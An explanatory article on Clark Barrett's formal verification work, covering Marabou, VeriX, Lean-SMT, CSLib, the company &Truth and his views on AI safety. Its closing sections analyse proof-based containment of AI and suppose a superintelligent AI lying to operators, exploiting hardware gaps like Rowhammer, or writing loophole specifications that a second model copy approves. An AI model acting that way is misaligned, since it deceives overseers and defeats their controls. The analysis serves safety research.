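Users have to trust Marabou when it reports that no counterexample exists, just as they have to trust an SMT solver that reports "unsatisfiable". In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues admitted that rounding errors could make an answer wrong and suggested producing proofs that another program could check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) credits them with the first method of its kind.

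Their proof is a tree with a branch for each case the solver considered. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for the equations, chosen so that the weighted sum cannot hold within the variables' bounds. In the small network, the case x ≥ 0 has the equations y = h₁ + h₂, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. Adding them gives y = x, which cannot hold if y > 1 and x ≤ 1. A checker only has to do the sums and confirm that the branches cover every phase.

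Isac and colleagues tried this on 113 ACAS Xu queries for which Marabou found no counterexample. The proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends, and all but 77 passed. They gave those 77 to cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic. It took under 20 seconds on each and confirmed that Marabou's answers were right despite the flawed proofs.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. But the researchers had to switch off the parts of Marabou that the proof system didn't yet support, so the slowdown for users may be greater. The proofs also didn't cover Marabou's initial simplifications. Later work includes *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), on a checker with its own proof of correctness, and *PICID* (2025), which uses the proofs to learn new clauses during the search, much as SMT solvers do.

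### Explaining a decision

A verifier can also help explain why a network gave a particular answer. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) defines an explanation as a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantee the same answer when held fixed, as long as the other features change by no more than a chosen amount ε.

VeriX goes through the features one at a time. For each one, it uses a verifier to check whether the answer could change if that feature and all those already found irrelevant varied by up to ε. If the answer can't change, the feature is irrelevant too. If it can, VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how changing it can lead to a different answer.

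For a handwritten "2", the explanation included black background pixels as well as white ones from the digit. The background pixels apparently mattered because they ruled out a stroke on the left that would make the digit a "0". Explanation methods that divide the picture into segments and pick the most prominent would have missed these background pixels.

The guarantee covers only changes no larger than ε, and it requires one verification query per feature, or 784 for a standard image of a digit. The explanation isn't always the smallest possible, because it depends on the order in which VeriX processes the features.

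### Networks that steer machines

Even if a collision-avoidance network is proven to give sensible advice, the aircraft could still collide, because the outcome depends on how they move after each piece of advice and on what the network advises next. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Sydney Katz, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this kind of loop.

They wanted to prove that a system always reaches a goal and never enters an unsafe state. The usual method works forward from the possible starting states and calculates a region that contains everywhere the system could be after each step. These regions include some states the system can't actually reach, and the excess can build up. FABRIC also works backward from the end and joins the two halves:

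- To prove that the system reaches its goal, the forward region must lie entirely inside a set of states from which the goal is certain.
- To prove that it stays safe, the forward regions must not touch the unsafe states or any state that could lead to them in the remaining steps.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) had set out this approach two months earlier.

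On a simulated car with the largest of three networks, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds to prove in a single run that the car reaches its goal and stays safe. FABRIC proved the first property in 385 seconds and the second in 409, which made it 3.7 times faster overall. FABRIC was slower on an easy problem with a cart, and it took about twice as long as forward analysis to prove both properties for an aircraft's attitude control. The car model has four variables and the aircraft model six, and Akinwande and colleagues say that their methods still struggle as the number of variables grows.

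### Faster rivals

The most successful verifiers now rely on bound propagation, which passes limits through the network layer by layer. The simplest version would fail on the small network above because it calculates only that h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so y could be as high as 2.

Better versions keep track of how the limits depend on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above the line (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without splitting into cases. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

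α,β-CROWN, developed by a team under Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, works this way and splits ReLUs into cases when the bounds are too loose. It won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, for the fourth year running in 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. It came first again in 2026 among the thirteen tools listed by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

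Marabou was not on that list, so the 2026 results don't allow a direct comparison. Haoze Wu co-wrote the report, as well as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 Marabou finished second, with the highest score of any tool that didn't use a graphics processor. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues responded to the speed problem by planning to add graphics-processor support, and they argued that Marabou accepts a wider range of questions than more specialized tools.

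Verifiers now also combine the two approaches. Marabou runs a form of bound propagation by default, and α,β-CROWN uses an exact solver on some smaller networks. Reluplex showed that verifying a useful network was possible, but bound propagation has been clearly faster.

Even the fastest tools are far from being able to verify large language models. The 2026 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights and probably the largest network in the competition. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Proofs about image classifiers also usually cover only small changes to one picture.

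### What should an image classifier satisfy?

The ACAS Xu team could write specifications because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and because they had a table of correct answers. Nobody has a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a pedestrian, so researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove robustness, meaning that no small change to a given picture changes the network's answer. The proof covers only that picture and small changes to it, and it can succeed even if the network labels a pedestrian as a mailbox.

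Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou can check meaningful changes to an image, such as more brightness or an even haze, if someone can write them as linear constraints. Weather is harder to define, so Haoze Wu, Barrett and others trained a second network to generate altered images and verified that the classifier's answer stayed the same across the second network's outputs. This guarantee is much more relevant, but it depends on how well the second network imitates real weather.

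They also point to an "embedding gap" between requirements for a whole system, which engineers state in terms of cars and roads, and properties of a network, which concern lists of numbers. A language called Vehicle, which uses Marabou as its default verifier, helps engineers translate between the two, though they still have to decide what to require.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Even the order of additions can change the result slightly, as with (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in standard double-precision arithmetic. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail in the one that runs, especially when an output is close to the limit. Isac and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard on exploiting such errors in verified networks.

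Their checkable proofs deal with rounding inside the verifier, but not inside the network when it runs. Rounding in the network has also been a problem for VNN-COMP's organizers. Under their earlier rules, which allowed a small tolerance, one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers began running every counterexample in one fixed software environment and stopped letting borderline ones overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed environment also rounds.

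Barrett and colleagues used Marabou to verify quantized networks, which use whole numbers so that they can run on small devices. They wrote the rounding steps into the constraints, so the proof can match the device's arithmetic much more closely. This is only a partial solution, because most large networks still use floating-point numbers.

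## AI-assisted verification, the company &amp;Truth and Barrett's view of AI safety

In June 2023 Barrett attended a Google workshop on the risks of generative AI. People there worried that if AI could find security holes, existing systems would become less safe. Barrett replied that formal verification was already a solution, but nobody responded. In March 2025 he went to a San Francisco summit on guaranteed safe AI, a program for building AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and almost every talk mentioned formal methods. *CSLib* (Barrett, 2026), his slides for a May 2026 talk, describes both events and lists his own contribution to the second as "Silence…".

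Barrett and 22 others wrote up the workshop in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023). They warned that attackers were already using generative AI, and acknowledged that their account leaned toward the views of the workshop's attendees.

Barrett lists the usual reasons for the skepticism of 2023: proofs take a huge effort from experts, automatic methods are too weak, and verification costs more than it is worth. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Verifying it took more than 20 person-years of proof work and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof, according to the white paper by Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), also titled *CSLib*. A drone running seL4 then withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team, but few companies could justify the price.

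Barrett argues that AI changes both sides of this calculation. Models write large amounts of code that contains bugs, and they help attackers find those bugs. They are also getting much better at writing proofs, which used to be the part that took the most work. An unreliable model can still be useful here, because a checker rejects wrong proofs and a mistake only wastes time. Wrong specifications are harder to catch, because finding them requires knowing what the programmer wanted.

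### Getting specifications from a language model

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a paper Barrett co-wrote, called specification a "showstopper" for verifying AI-written code. Existing tools could already turn a program into logic and often find the proof, but an expert still had to write down what the program should do. The paper proposed that a model produce an English description and a formal specification along with the code. Clover then runs six checks, comparing each pair of the three in both directions.

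For example, the specification of a function that returns the largest number in a list requires the result to be at least as large as every item and to be an item itself. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned some enormous number could pass. To catch this, Clover gives GPT-4 only the specification, with the function renamed "foo" so that the name doesn't reveal its purpose, and asks for new code. If the specification is too weak, the new code will probably behave differently from the original.

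Only some of Clover's checks are strict. It uses the verifier Dafny to prove that the code meets its specification and that two specifications are equivalent. But it compares two pieces of code by running them on sample inputs, and it relies on GPT-4 to judge whether two English descriptions mean the same thing.

On a set of textbook programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct ones and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six wrong programs in a public collection of human-written ones. All of these programs were small, self-contained exercises, and Clover requires an English description precise enough to determine what the program does on every input, which few real projects have.

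*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Barrett co-wrote with his former adviser David Dill and others, moved on to whole data structures. It takes code written in Rust and a developer's tests, and has a model add everything that Verus, a verifier for Rust, needs for a proof.

One of their examples is a ring buffer, an array whose end joins up with its beginning. If it has five slots, numbered 0 to 4, and its contents start at slot 3 and stop before slot 1, then it holds the items in slots 3, 4 and 0. VeriStruct works on it in this order:

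1. A planner decides which kinds of annotation the code needs.
2. The model writes a "view", a simpler mathematical picture of the data. Here it is a plain sequence of three items plus the capacity, so adding an item just means putting it at the end of the sequence.
3. The model writes down facts that must always hold, such as that both markers point to real slots.
4. It specifies what each function requires and guarantees, then adds hints for the proof.
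5. Verus tries to prove everything. If it fails, VeriStruct matches the error message to a set of repair instructions and has the model try again, for up to five rounds.

At each step, VeriStruct generates three versions and keeps the one that lets Verus verify the most functions. It never changes the code or the tests. The tests are there to catch empty specifications, because Verus has to prove each test's assertions from what the functions guarantee and can't do so if they guarantee nothing.

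| Method | Model | Modules solved | Functions verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStruct | OpenAI o1 | 10 of 11 | 128 of 129 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 11 | 102 of 129 |
| Repeated prompting with error messages | OpenAI o1 | 4 of 11 | 52 of 129 |

VeriStruct took about 53 minutes on all eleven modules together. For a bitmap (a long row of bits), the model found a simpler view than the human experts had. The modules were small, though, with 5 to 21 functions each, including test functions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so a current one might well need less of VeriStruct's scaffolding. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, so a specification can still be too weak in other cases.

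### From Lean to cvc5 and back

With Dafny or Verus, the user has to trust the verifier and the SMT solver behind it. Lean requires less trust because its small core checks every step, but writing out every step is slow. Barrett and colleagues at Stanford, Iowa and Minas Gerais therefore built a tool that passes this work to cvc5 and returns a proof Lean can check. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the tool with a proof that a group has only one identity element. A group is a set with an operation, such as the integers with addition, and its identity element, here 0, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it.

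1. Lean-SMT rewrites the goal in the simpler logic that SMT solvers use, replacing the word "group" with the rules a group obeys.
2. It asks cvc5 whether those rules could hold while the goal is false.
3. cvc5 reports that they could not, and supplies a proof.
4. Lean-SMT translates the proof into Lean one step at a time.
5. Lean's core checks the result against the original goal.

A bug in cvc5 or in the translation can make this process fail, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem. Among other differences, SMT-LIB assumes that every type has at least one member, while Lean allows empty types. If a proof relies on that assumption and Lean can't confirm it, Lean-SMT abandons the step.

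The 2025 version of Lean-SMT handled about 200 of cvc5's 662 proof rules and left any other step for the user to prove. cvc5 produced 21,595 proofs from a set of competition problems, and Lean-SMT checked 15,271 of them, or 71%. Some of those had gaps, and the complete share was 65%. Ethos, a faster checker that requires users to trust more code, checked 98%. On 5,000 problems from the proof assistant Isabelle, Lean-SMT checked 2,866 proofs, compared with 2,180 for Isabelle's own Sledgehammer working with the solver veriT. Mohamed and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to cvc5 being the stronger solver.

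Lean-SMT did not yet support floating-point numbers, text or strings of bits. Programs use all three constantly, so the gap mattered more for software than for mathematics.

### CSLib and Boole

Barrett says in his slides that writing Lean proofs is very different from reasoning about code. CSLib, an open-source library for Lean, is meant to connect the two. It is modeled on Mathlib, a library in which mathematicians around the world have written up a large part of their subject in Lean. AI developers have used Mathlib to train their provers. Before CSLib, Lean had no comparable library for computer science.

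Half of the project is a collection of definitions, algorithms and theorems. For the sorting method mergesort, one theorem states that the output is in order and has the same items as the input, so a program that always returned an empty list would not satisfy it. Another states that sorting n items takes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, or 10,000 for a thousand items. But Lean counts only the comparisons that the programmer marks by hand, so if one is left unmarked, Lean can prove a limit that is too low.

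The other half is for checking ordinary programs, and its center is a language called Boole. Programmers would go on writing Rust, C++ or Python, and a translator would turn their code into Boole. A tool then works out what Lean has to prove, and Lean-SMT or an AI prover tries to prove it. In the white paper's example, a loop adds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. The programmer supplies an invariant: whenever the loop is about to add i, the total so far is i(i − 1)/2. Lean then has to confirm three main things:

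- The invariant holds at the start, when i and the total are both 0.
- Each pass preserves it, because i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2.
- The loop stops with i = n, so the final total is n(n − 1)/2.

Lean-SMT proves all of this without help. In February 2026, the translators from everyday languages were still mostly planned. In May, Barrett listed "programs in realistic programming languages" among the next steps.

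CSLib's founding steering committee has six members. Barrett, Jim Grundy and Leonardo de Moura have posts at Amazon, Swarat Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli are at Google DeepMind, and Fabrizio Montesi is at the University of Southern Denmark. De Moura created Lean and, like Barrett, was one of the founders of SMT. The committee raises money and sets the project's direction, while a separate team led by Montesi manages the code.

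Barrett and colleagues expect AI to speed up CSLib's development and CSLib to provide training data for AI. For now they allow AI tools only an advisory role, and people review every definition and proof before it is added to the library. By the end of 2027, they expect CSLib to have helped with at least one important discovery in computer science and with the complete verification of a sizable real system, which are ambitious goals for such a young project.

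### The company

On October 29, 2026, Barrett and two co-founders announced &Truth, a company they had started early that year. Barrett is co-chief executive with Chris Hsu, who ran the investment firm Kilometre Capital. Ilya Sergey, the chief science officer, founded a research group at the National University of Singapore and co-wrote Loom, one of the tools that the CSLib white paper names as a basis for Boole. Ullrich (2026), who helped design the current version of Lean, announced that he was joining as "Chief Lean Officer" while keeping his role at the organization that develops Lean. He linked to a New York Times feature on the company from the same day.

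&Truth is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. It raised $70 million in seed funding from unnamed "AI safety and venture capital leaders". According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, it had no product, price or customer to show at launch. The company plans to build on Lean and CSLib, release its basic libraries as open source, and create a "specification factory" that turns business requirements into formal specifications.

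The company claims that AI speeds up formal verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Together these would make verification 10,000 times faster, and the 20 person-years of proof work on seL4, or roughly 40,000 working hours, would take about four hours. The announcement included no benchmark results for either figure, as Kim (2026) noted in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, so both rest on the company's word so far. Sergey said in the same announcement that trust in software should rest on checkable proof and "not any company's word, including ours".

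Barrett has kept his Stanford post, according to TrustList, and his May slides still listed Amazon as his second affiliation. He is also on the committee that sets CSLib's direction, and his company, &Truth, now depends on CSLib. The library is open source, so competitors can use it too, but &Truth has an interest in what gets built first.

A week before the launch, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had published results of the kind &Truth is promising. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on the 2023 workshop report with Barrett, was one of the researchers. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs ran to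 180 million lines, 375 times as many as for seL4. Machine-written proofs can be very wordy, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much Claude proved. It does suggest that CSLib's rule that people review every proof can't last at this scale.

The proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where outside code calls into a library. They were about compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, whereas a proof about Boole code doesn't cover what a compiler does to the original. Kim notes that the results assume a model of how Linux behaves and apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence for the first factor of 100 than anything &Truth has published for the second.

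### Barrett on AI risk

Barrett has said fairly little in public about how dangerous AI might become. In an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he wrote that the Stanford center counts existential risk among its concerns. Existential risk means the chance that AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. He added that techniques for understanding, decomposing and explaining complex AI systems would be crucial for reducing this risk. He gave no probability or date, and he didn't mention proof.

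He went further as a co-author of a 2024 position paper. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, they note, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want such a system to come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
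- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Barrett is thirteenth of the seventeen authors, so the paper is good evidence that he supports the general approach but weaker evidence that he agrees with every view in it. He later spoke in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a series on the same program. The announcement, *When AI met AR*, described a talk on how AI and automated reasoning (AR) could together help with AI safety.

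In his May 2026 slides, Barrett calls code reasoning "base camp" for the Everest of AI safety, since many other approaches would become possible once machines could reason reliably about programs. One is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient checks before running it. AI agents could give each other guarantees in the same way. He also presents verified code as an early example of containing an AI, and writes that "even a superintelligent AI would be bound by the formal framework".

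### How much would a proof contain?

Barrett is right about the proof itself. Lean's core applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, and greater intelligence doesn't make a false theorem provable. To get a false theorem accepted, a superintelligent AI would need to find a bug in the core, which is one reason to keep the core small.

But the proof covers only the program, and the AI that wrote it could still do harm by other means, such as using a fully verified email server to send its operators a persuasive lie. Proving things about the AI itself would mean verifying a network far larger than any current tool can handle. A more practical approach, and probably the one Barrett has in mind, is to let the AI run only code that comes with a proof and have a trusted checker reject everything else.

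The gate is only as good as the specification it enforces. The CSLib white paper contains an example of a specification that doesn't match its description. The caption to the Boole program says that it computes the sum of the first n positive integers. For n = 3 that would be 6, but the program adds 0, 1 and 2 and returns 3. The proof is correct, because the formal specification requires the result to be n(n − 1)/2, and Lean can't detect the error in the English caption. Eight experts wrote the paper, and the mismatch occurred even without an AI looking for loopholes.

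A proof depends just as much on its model of the machine. A proof about memory normally assumes that a stored value stays the same until the program changes it. But on some chips, an attack known as Rowhammer can flip bits in one row of memory by repeatedly reading the row next to it, so the proof doesn't apply to those chips. A superintelligent AI would have strong reasons to look for such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to safety. Such a model is conceivable for a memory chip, but nobody has one for a human operator. They also accept that "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data.

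The specification problem has a decent answer, at least for software. Some requirements don't depend on what the programmer wanted. For example, no program should read outside its own memory, so one expert can write that rule once for everybody. Barrett had used a similar idea years earlier in Symbolic QED, which checks that a processor gives the same result twice. For requirements that do depend on intent, Clover compares the formal version with the English one, a kind of check that could have caught the problem with the caption. VeriStruct compares the formal version with tests.

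These tools are meant to find accidental mistakes, though. An AI could deliberately write a specification that passed every test but left a loophole, and a second copy of the same model might well approve it. So when the goal is to contain an AI rather than find ordinary bugs, the specification has to come from people or from a system they have separate reasons to trust. Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof if a checker has accepted them, but someone does have to read what they prove, so it helps that specifications are small. A shared library like CSLib would also let many people check the same definitions.
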